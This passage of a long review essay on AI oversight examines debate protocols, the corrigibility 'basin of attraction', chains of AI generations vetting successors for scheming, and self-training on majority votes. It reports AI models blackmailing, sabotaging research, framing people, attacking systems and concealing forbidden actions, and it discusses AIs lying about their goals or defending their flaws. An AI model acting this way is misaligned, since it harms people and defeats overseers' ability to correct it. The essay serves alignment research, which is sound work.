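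Some evidence supports this reply. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which human and AI judges were less accurate when they questioned a single model than when they watched two models debate. The single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But they also cite an experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People's verdicts varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable, which is a bad sign for a method that ends with one person judging one step.

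### What doubly-efficient debate adds

The original theory of debate allows both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use this assumption to find out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that is wrong. Naming one of about a million operations takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the operation's two inputs and its claimed output. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation.

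Real debaters have limited computing power, and refuting a lie might take far more of it than inventing one. In doubly-efficient debate, proposed in 2023, the honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the computation itself, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of questions for the human judge doesn't grow with the length of the computation. However, the method requires one debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check.

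People don't always agree, so the main version of this protocol uses probabilities. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning, leaves one out, and claims that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The number of ratings grows with the square of K, a measure of how sensitive the result is to the oracle's answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times that amount. For a computation with a million steps, the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000.

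Even a constant number of ratings can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling a single objection takes about 20 million ratings when K is 1. A more careful proof could probably reduce this a great deal.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Shorter debates, in which Alice leaves most of the argument unwritten, have a different weakness. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, and divides the claim into a thousand subclaims, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. Bob can run a quick test to show that the number is not prime, so one of the subclaims must be false. But finding which one means factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. This is called an obfuscated argument, because both debaters may know that it contains a flaw but neither can find it.

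In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice has to pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. If Alice can't find it either, she can't show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and Bob wins.

This protects the judge but also rejects some true claims. Even if the number is prime, Alice loses with this argument, because lowering the probability of each subclaim by a tenth of a percentage point could overturn the conclusion. To win, Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when every part relies on imprecise human judgement.

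The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the mistake, and became co-authors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler protocol. In one example, a conclusion is true if most papers on a subject support it, and Alice claims that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper that Bob picks at random from those she says support it has at least a 1/4 chance of being misreported. But if Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false report could change the result. Bob can then show that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

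The debate continues with the paper that Bob picked, which Alice supports with further subclaims. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each of d levels, one run of the debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 runs are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. Each run needs at most one human judgement, whereas checking every claim at the bottom level would take 9.5 billion judgements if every claim has 99 subclaims.

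This protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If the sensitivity is 4 at all five levels and the questions at the bottom are all different, being right 95% of the time takes at least 922 queries. This count includes the honest debater's own predictions of what people would say.

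### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater but keep the oracle. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method, including this one, works for all computations that use an oracle. The proof relies on computations like the one with 1,000 questions, where one false answer changes the result.

They therefore consider computations whose result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. In their simplest protocol, the prover lists every question and answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which makes it practically impossible to change an entry later. The prover then proves cryptographically that the computation, using these answers, produces the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those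 questions.

With ε = 1%, the verifier checks the answers to 200 questions, whether the computation involves ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 14%, and repeating the protocol makes that probability as small as needed. If 1% or fewer are false, they can't affect the result.

Other versions make different assumptions. In this table, σ sets the required confidence, with a false result passing at most once in 2 to the power σ, and "about" leaves out constant and logarithmic factors:

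| Assumption | Provers it protects against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust; no question depends on an earlier answer | All | About σ/ε |
| Robust; questions come in d stages that depend on earlier answers | All | About σd/ε |
| Robust | Those with realistic computing power | 2/ε |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those with realistic computing power | 1 |

In the last version, the prover encodes all the questions and answers as low-degree polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a single question, at a random point, almost certainly reveals any false answer. This could work for a database, which has a standard translation into a polynomial, but it doesn't suit a human oracle, because a random point almost never corresponds to a question that a person could understand.

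Robustness is more realistic for human judgement, but the fraction ε has to cover both people's mistakes and the prover's lies. Suppose a computation tolerates 2% wrong answers and people get 1% of its questions wrong. The verifier then has to keep the prover's lies below the remaining 1%, which takes 200 checks instead of 100. The prover may also be able to use early lies to steer the computation towards questions people get wrong.

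Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This helps only with scattered errors.

### When the human is systematically wrong

Under the guarantees for debate, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. In the caffeine example, if three quarters of raters see a flaw that isn't there, Alice still wins by predicting 3/4.

In 2025 Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute published a debate protocol for a human who answers at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, when nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob picks out a set of at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the human is asked one of these during the debate, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other.

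If the assumption about people is right, an honest Bob can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the correct answers. Alice then can't win by exploiting human mistakes. But a dishonest Bob can use the same ability to replace correct answers with false ones. Alice therefore wins only with an argument that survives any such changes, at least when both debaters have unlimited computing power.

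The fraction ε means little unless we specify which questions it covers. It could cover a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the questions that trained debaters ask. People might be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, while debaters learn to ask mainly about that 1%. If debate makes no question more than 20 times as common as normal, the error rate can rise from 1% to at most 20%, but nothing in the protocol sets such a limit.

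Researchers can observe the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask, but how often people answer those questions wrongly is still an assumption.

A second difficulty is that Bob's set of questions is far too large to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For any question, Alice and Bob can ask Cliff whether to reject the human's answer, and they reset Cliff each time to keep the decisions consistent. They also try a random sample of questions on Cliff to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff has to work out a good strategy before the debate has developed, and Hilton and Irving don't know how to avoid this.

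A commenter pointed out a problem with narrow subjects: if all the questions relevant to a dispute make up less than a fraction ε of the total, Bob can replace all of their answers, and Alice loses even when the statement is true. The commenter assumed that Bob chooses which answers to replace after seeing the statement, as he does in the version with Cliff. The problem is a serious limitation for AI safety research, because most of its questions are rare among those that people normally answer.

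The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε, since many important questions have no known correct answers. We can count the answers Cliff rejects without knowing which are correct, but not the ones the human gets wrong.

One reply was that expert teams with more time can sometimes give better answers to compare with, which is also the idea behind auditing a sample to estimate an error rate. This helps only if the experts don't share the mistake. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the system can allow for and still make useful progress, which may differ from the actual amount of error.

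### Replacing the human with an AI judge

The debate theorems hold for any oracle, including one that is always wrong, so they remain true if an AI model replaces the human oracle. But as with Toom's rule, the proof works equally well for truth and falsehood, and the winning answer is then the one that follows from the AI judge's own verdicts. If the judge labels an unsafe command as safe, the debater who calls it safe can win, and this result is correct under the theorem.

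Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a model trained to imitate human ratings is likely to be a flawed oracle. They left open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some questions. In their plan, people judge debates only during training. Once the system is in use, it relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

Interactive proofs and program checkers work just as well when ordinary software does the checking, provided the statement is precise. A language model doing the checking has to follow the rules every time, and it should get its random choices from a separate generator that the prover can't predict. Zhang and colleagues add that there must be a known limit on how often the model passes a false claim, whatever the prover does. A good average score isn't enough, because a prover can exploit the model's biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

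An AI judge has an advantage over a human one because its weights are stored in a file and its verdicts are ordinary computations, whereas nobody has the code for human judgement. In principle, a single prover could use the classical methods to prove that a certain model gave a certain verdict, without a second debater or an assumption of robustness. This might take too much computation in practice, and it would show only that the model gave the verdict, not that the verdict is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat language models as opaque verifiers whose structure debaters can't exploit, and leave open how many queries such a verifier would need.

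If the computation is robust, Chen and colleagues' result still protects against a lying prover. For the final answer to be true as well, the judge's mistakes and the prover's lies must together affect no more than a fraction ε of the queries the computation makes.

Hilton and Irving's protocol is the most useful of these results for an AI judge, because it is the only one designed for systematic errors in unknown places. An AI judge is also easier to study than a human one because it can answer far more sample questions, although measuring its error rate still requires knowing the correct answers. But the protocol works only if Bob can tell where the judge is wrong. If Bob and the judge are copies of a model that never learnt that a command is unsafe, Bob has no reason to reject the judge's answer about it.

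## Whether aligned AIs would correct flaws in their successors

An AI that never learnt that a command is unsafe has no reason to object when its successor uses that command. But if the AI wants people to find its mistakes, it may help them find this one. Some researchers think such cooperation could make each generation of AI better aligned than the last, even if the first is imperfect. This is the strongest argument that AIs could improve their goals rather than just preserve them.

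### The basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist or grow. A corrigible AI would instead build successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences only roughly, but it can predict that the overseer would want the next AI to understand them better.

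AIs that start with different misunderstandings would therefore all move towards the same target. The set of starting points that lead to the same end state is called a basin of attraction. Christiano compares a series of corrigible AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

Reliability amplification treats every copy of an AI as either benign or adversarial, although an AI's values could also drift slightly as its team grows. This simplification depends on corrigible AIs correcting small drifts, so that the only failures that matter are those large enough to destroy corrigibility.

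Christiano expects corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn. An AI needs to know very little about people to predict that they don't want to be misled, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. More capable AIs should predict this better.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* extends the argument to any sufficiently capable AI whose goals are close enough to human values. Such an AI could work out that its designers probably made mistakes and that it should keep learning what people value. It would also have to accept that it can't use its present goals to judge a replacement, because any replacement would look worse by that standard.

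Both versions of the argument require that the AI can notice the flaw, wants it fixed, and fixes more flaws than it introduces. Suppose each AI, when building its successor, fixes half the flaws it inherited and adds ten new ones. If the first AI has 100 flaws, the next three have 60, 40 and 30, and the number settles near 20, as it would if the first AI had none. In this example, AIs that build imperfectly can still reduce a large number of flaws, but never to zero.

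### How this differs from remembering a bit

Toom's rule preserves whichever value most cells hold, whether it is right or wrong. Christiano argues for an asymmetry, in which AIs that are nearly right move towards the truth instead of staying where they started.

Suppose an overseer wants an AI to take a moderate amount of risk, 50 on a scale of 100. One AI believes the overseer wants 40 and another believes 70. If each passes on its belief, their successors will aim for 40 and 70. If each instead asks the overseer and corrects half its error, the successors will aim for 45 and 60, and later generations will approach 50. If the overseer's preference then changed to 80, both lines of successors would move toward 80.

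The asymmetry comes from the overseer, who acts as an anchor throughout. The AIs have to preserve the aim of finding out what the overseer wants, not the right answer itself, and nothing in the argument gives them that aim. An AI that wants 70 for its own sake has no reason to ask the overseer, so it is outside the basin. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* accepts this limit and adds that a model trained on human writing may by default reason as a human would, with interests of its own to protect.

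### Flaws that an AI would defend

An AI might approve of its own flaw. In one example from the debate over Christiano's essay, an AI comes to believe it must protect its operator's friends, even if the operator later turns against them. If the operator then orders it to obey without exceptions, it may keep making an exception for the friends and lie about it.

Defenders of the basin reply that an AI that lies about its goals has already left the basin, and that a corrigible AI would help people look for such flaws. This describes corrigibility fairly, but it doesn't show how far an AI can drift before it starts to defend its flaws.

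The answer depends partly on why the AI accepts correction. Christiano warns that if it does so only because it shares people's long-term goals, a slight difference in goals could turn it into an opponent. He prefers an AI that acts on the overseer's current preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. He concedes that corrigibility learnt in training can fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learnt behaviour can.

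A basin can also be wide in most directions and narrow in a few. An AI that misjudges its overseer's taste in music will probably accept correction, but an equally small error about when it may ignore instructions could make it reject all correction. Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to an AI's mind would be disastrous, and says the task is to design AIs whose likely errors fall in the safe directions.

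A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) suggests that an AI should learn to reason carefully about values, because general principles of reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions, and flaws in bad principles tend to show up in practice. Principles that lead to false predictions would plausibly be exposed this way, but a mistaken value is less likely to be, because it needn't cause any prediction to fail.

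### When the overseer is wrong

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* focuses on the concern that the overseer's own values may be distorted too. An overseer who avoids opposing arguments and prefers agreeable advisers could use a corrigible AI to avoid disagreement more effectively. The overseer and the AI would end up with good values only if there were a basin around human values as well as one around corrigibility. But if there is a basin around human values, an AI that learns those values directly could also recover from initial errors, so corrigibility loses some of its advantage.

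One commenter replied that corrigibility at least avoids permanently locking in an AI's best guess about human values. The essay's author answered that an overseer's bad habits could become permanent just as easily, and that if an AI had learnt values directly, people could at least inspect them and might see the problem.

There may also be several end points. People correct the AI, but the AI helps shape the society in which the next generation forms its opinions. Another commenter asked whether a series of steps, each of which seems good to people at the time, could lead to an outcome that people today would rightly reject, and the basin argument does not rule this out.

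### Flaws that appear only later

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that developers will fix all the flaws they can detect and then have nothing left to guide them. The essay compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but have to deliver a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and poor handling, but to prepare for the storm, the builders have to calculate stresses that the lake can't produce.

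An AI's alignment will come under severe strain after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Developers have no theory that predicts how its behaviour will have changed by then. They can train an AI on examples of a fault until the fault disappears from tests, but this may only teach the AI to pass the tests.

An AI may be unable to warn people that it will stop deferring to them. Someone can follow a habit for years and reject it only after examining it closely. An AI might similarly defer to people out of habit, sincerely report that it is corrigible, and stop deferring once it has thought about why it defers.

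This could be misleading. Suppose that one of the ten new flaws in each generation of the earlier example is undetectable. The detectable flaws settle at 18, while the undetectable ones increase by one every generation. After 20 generations there are more undetectable flaws than detectable ones, although the number that developers can see has barely changed for a long time.

A commenter objected that there should be a middle stage, in which the AI starts to run into a problem and reports it while it still wants help. The essay's author replied that most of the changes that came to mind would be too sudden for this, but conceded that some could be gradual. Another commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages and could tell someone about their growing doubts. The author agreed that this was a decent analogy.

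The essay's argument doesn't support its conclusion that this way of building AI is almost certain to fail. It lists many ways an AI could pass every test and fail later, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is, and the author admits that searching for such flaws could exaggerate the risk. The argument does show that developers can't assume hidden flaws are disappearing just because they find fewer visible ones.

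### When each generation assesses the next

An AI that wants to fix its successor's flaws may still fail to notice them. Bowkis and colleagues examine this possibility in a plan where each generation of AI supplies the safety evidence for the next.

The plan starts with Agent 0, which developers have confirmed is not scheming, meaning it doesn't pursue a hidden goal. Copies of Agent 0 work with people to align Agent 1 and to estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so its predecessor can still do the research needed to align it.

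If Agent 0 is scheming, it can sabotage everything that follows. Bowkis and colleagues set this case aside and argue that the plan could fail even if Agent 0 is well-meaning. Each assessment has to establish that the next agent isn't scheming and that people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to rely on the following assessment. An honest agent that makes undetectable mistakes meets the first requirement but not the second.

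Such mistakes are likely because nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply about the new agent. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Once agents design the measures of alignment themselves, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that relies on it.

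An aligned AI could also err when it combines the evidence about its successor. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, and ten studies all clear it. Each study misses a scheming agent half the time and always clears an honest one. If the studies are independent, the probability that the successor is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption that makes them miss any scheming agent, the probability is about 9%.

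If the same odds applied separately to each of ten successive agents, the chance that none of them was scheming would be 38%. The people who assumed independence would estimate it at 99%.

In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks this protection, because the first clear sign that an assessment was too optimistic could be a catastrophe caused by the AI that was assessed.

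Developers currently get some safe feedback. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic's researchers have investigated the causes. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their objection applies most strongly to later agents capable enough to hide a failure or make the first failure irreversible.

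### Whether undecidability rules out a chain of certifiers

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broader claim that no hierarchy of AI supervisors can ever certify that a general, self-modifying AI will stay safe. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

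For any program Q, one could build an assistant that runs Q in the background and does something unsafe if Q ever finishes. A perfect safety checker for all programs could then determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every Q, so no such checker can exist.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a program's safety status stays the same when the program modifies itself. The theorem also applies to a second AI that supervises the first, and to each supervisor above that.

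The theorem about modification is sound, but Gumbau Mezquita wrongly concludes from it that no algorithm can determine whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The modified program is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the original was safe also knows that the modification will make it unsafe. The question that no algorithm can answer is whether the original was safe.

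Even if no general method can determine whether every program is safe, it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is. Developers can therefore accept only successors that come with a proof of safety, though this means rejecting some that are safe but too complicated to prove safe. The supervisor can be a small, fixed program that checks these proofs, so it doesn't have to be as intelligent as the AI it supervises or able to modify itself.

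For example, suppose an AI keeps rewriting the program that controls a drug pump. A fixed piece of code, which the AI can't change, reduces any dose above 10 milligrams to 10 and gives no dose if the program takes too long. A proof about the fixed code guarantees the limit however the program's behaviour changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, but regards shields like this as sacrificing generality.

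Alignment is hard to certify because nobody can state "acts as people would want" as precisely as "never gives more than 10 milligrams". Undecidability rules out a universal checker, but a chain of certifiers could still have a sound foundation if each certifier proved a precise property. The plan Bowkis and colleagues describe relies on judgement rather than proof, so its weaknesses would remain even if a universal checker were possible.

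Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for any checker that looks only at a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, some program behaves well on all of them and badly elsewhere. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a program, and it doesn't cover a checker that reads the code.

### How alignment training generalises

Experiments can show whether correcting an AI's known faults also improves its behaviour elsewhere, but they have hardly tested the basin itself. According to Wilbin, Max Harms, a researcher who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, says there have been essentially no training runs or benchmarks to test the idea.

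Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

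Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the test results without a matching improvement in separate, broader audits, a weakness that the "misleading gloss" essay predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better. They matched the best result on the dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text and did better on the broader audit. In other experiments, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless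 behaviour.

The advice experiment also resembles one step within a basin of attraction, because Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in more than a fifth of the tests, itself wrote the examples that reduced the rate to about 1%. The most important part of the process was having the model compare each answer with the constitution and rewrite it. Without that, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

But people directed the process. Anthropic supplied the constitution, and the researchers chose Sonnet 4 to write the examples because tests had shown that the more capable Opus 4 misbehaved more. They also tried selecting examples with the scoring model that Anthropic used in training, but this worked even worse than the method that had reduced the rate to 15%. They think the scoring model, like Claude, was poor at judging how to behave in these dilemmas, so it couldn't correct the flaw.

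The effect of a correction can also depend on what the model learnt before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models given the same alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

These results show that some methods generalise much better than others, but they don't show that any method generalises reliably. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Flaws are also becoming harder to notice, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and Lindsey's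 team now puts more effort into directly monitoring models' internal activity.

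## Experiments in which models train on their own verdicts

When Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote its own training examples, people supplied the standard. Other researchers have tried to train models only on the models' own verdicts, without a human standard. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether a closed loop improves, holds steady or decays. But many of them have a hidden anchor, meaning outside information that is easy to overlook, such as human-written text from earlier training.

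### Training on the majority answer

The most common method uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. It cycles through four steps:

1. The model answers each question in a batch many times.
2. The most common answer to a question becomes its label.
3. Each answer earns 1 point if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A training step makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model moves on to the next batch.

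In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on test questions without using the correct answers. They treated the model's most common answer out of 64 attempts at each question as correct. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as a copy trained on the correct answers to the same questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

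Models gained less on problems they were worse at before training. A smaller version of the same model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on questions outside its training set. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. It matched training on correct answers with two of the three training sets. With the third and hardest, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), it reached 75% of the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers.

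Surprisingly, this works even when the most common answer is often wrong. At the start of the AIME experiment, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 42. Out of ten attempts, three give 17, one gives 42, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The label is 17, the most common answer. The six scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

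Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and think it explains much of the success. But only wrong answers earn a point in this example, so accurate rewards can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether training only sharpens what a model already favours

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that this kind of training mostly makes a model surer of what it already believed. Suppose the majority answer to a question has probability p. In their analysis, the ideal response to one round of rewards raises this probability to

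mp / (mp + 1 − p),

where m is greater than 1 and is larger if training lets the model move further from its previous version. With m = 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%. Real training steps are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely, the model ends up always giving that answer. As with von Neumann's majority gate, this happens whether the answer is right or wrong.

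In one experiment, a small Qwen3 model trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured. In two it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in one it switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

Training on one question can also change the answers to others, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in batches of about 100 questions, the model's attempts at a question accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answer to that question. The rest came from the other questions. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but training on the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

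This works because the correct labels push the model in a shared direction, while the wrong ones push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. Making a batch 100 times larger increases the combined push from the correct labels about 100 times, but the push from the wrong ones only about 10 times.

The same reasoning explains why random mistakes in the rewards do little harm. If each reward has a probability ε of being reversed, a correct answer earns 1 − ε points on average and a wrong one earns ε. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 30% the model learns more slowly but in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this, then reversed the same share of rewards by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, which destroyed the training signal. As in Toom's theorem, errors are tolerated only if they are scattered, and Wilson and colleagues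 expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions.

The results show that majority-vote training can do more than make a model give its existing majority answers more consistently. On new problems where the model's majority answer was wrong, that answer became correct about three times as often as chance variation would explain. Still, most of the improvement came from single answers becoming more consistent, and training on correct answers worked better.

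Some of the benefit doesn't depend on correct labels. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet the model had improved on two other sets of problems. They suggest that it became more confident in general, which helps wherever the answer it already favored is right. They also cite research that attributes early gains partly to learning the expected answer format.

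### Why models collapse to a single answer

A model that trains on its own verdicts can get full reward by giving the same answer to every question. On the DAPO problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model improved for about 400 to 600 steps, then its reward jumped and its accuracy collapsed. It had begun to produce almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the other attempts at those questions also ended in 0.

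He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, and all five eventually made the model worse. One confidence reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favoured very short answers. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the words, and the model learnt to repeat itself. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

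The number of questions mattered more than most settings. Training remained stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 questions, but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when there are only a few questions, a model can settle on a separate answer to each. Its attempts at each question then agree and earn equal rewards, so training no longer changes the model. With thousands of questions, new disagreements keep arising, and giving every question the same answer is an easy way to remove them.

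In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) traces this collapse to the same sharing between questions that lets right answers spread. In the mathematical model, a small push towards one answer on every question can grow until it overwhelms the differences between questions. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a language model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions with one letter each showed a similar effect, ending up with the same letter for most of them.

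### What makes the training stable

Researchers can stop training before the collapse if they know when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues found the peak by keeping correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170. This anchor is small, but without it the rising reward would have looked like progress.

Across seven models, He and colleagues found that those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. They describe time to collapse as a test that needs no correct answers, but measuring it does require them, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate.

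Some remedies for collapse don't use correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the original model instead of updating them during training. This kept training stable and worked about as well as the usual method at its best. Training only on the one-third of problems where the model's attempts agreed most also prevented collapse, even after three passes through the data. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), using votes on rephrased versions of each question kept three Qwen models stable, while ordinary majority voting made all three much worse.

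None of these remedies detects when the majority answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by taking too few samples from errors that would remain in the model's most common answer even with unlimited samples. It tries to reduce only the effects of the first kind, because the second generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

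Other models can supply some outside information. When Liu trained a model to match the consensus of different models, its MATH-500 score rose by 4.5 points. Training on its own majority vote raised the score by 1.5 points, and training on correct answers raised it by 5.5. In another of Liu's comparisons, however, the model's own vote raised the MATH-500 score slightly more than the consensus did, by 9.0 points compared with 8.5.

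Tasks with checkable answers offer a stronger anchor. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using a software tool to check popular answers before rewarding them. In a study by He and colleagues, models checked their own solutions to a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find, but simple arithmetic determines whether a model's verdict on one is right. At first the model partly learnt to exploit its own checking, but the accuracy of its rewards then recovered and the model kept improving. The accuracy of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

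### Labels chosen for consistency

A model can also choose labels for many questions together so that they form a coherent set. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version of this internal coherence maximization. It uses a model that has learnt to predict text but has had no further training, and searches for the labels with the highest score:

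score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions).

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the other labels make most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it escape poor solutions.

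For example, suppose the model has to label "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "correct code is more harmless than cheating the tests" as true or false, along with the reverse of each claim. It would be logically consistent to call both claims true or both false. A model that has already learned what "harmless" means can more easily predict the first set of labels. This resolves the kind of ambiguity that remained with the three judges, whose votes fitted two opposite sets of answers. The information that resolves it comes from the human-written text the model trained on.

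The chosen labels worked remarkably well for training Llama models:

| Task | Accuracy with chosen labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
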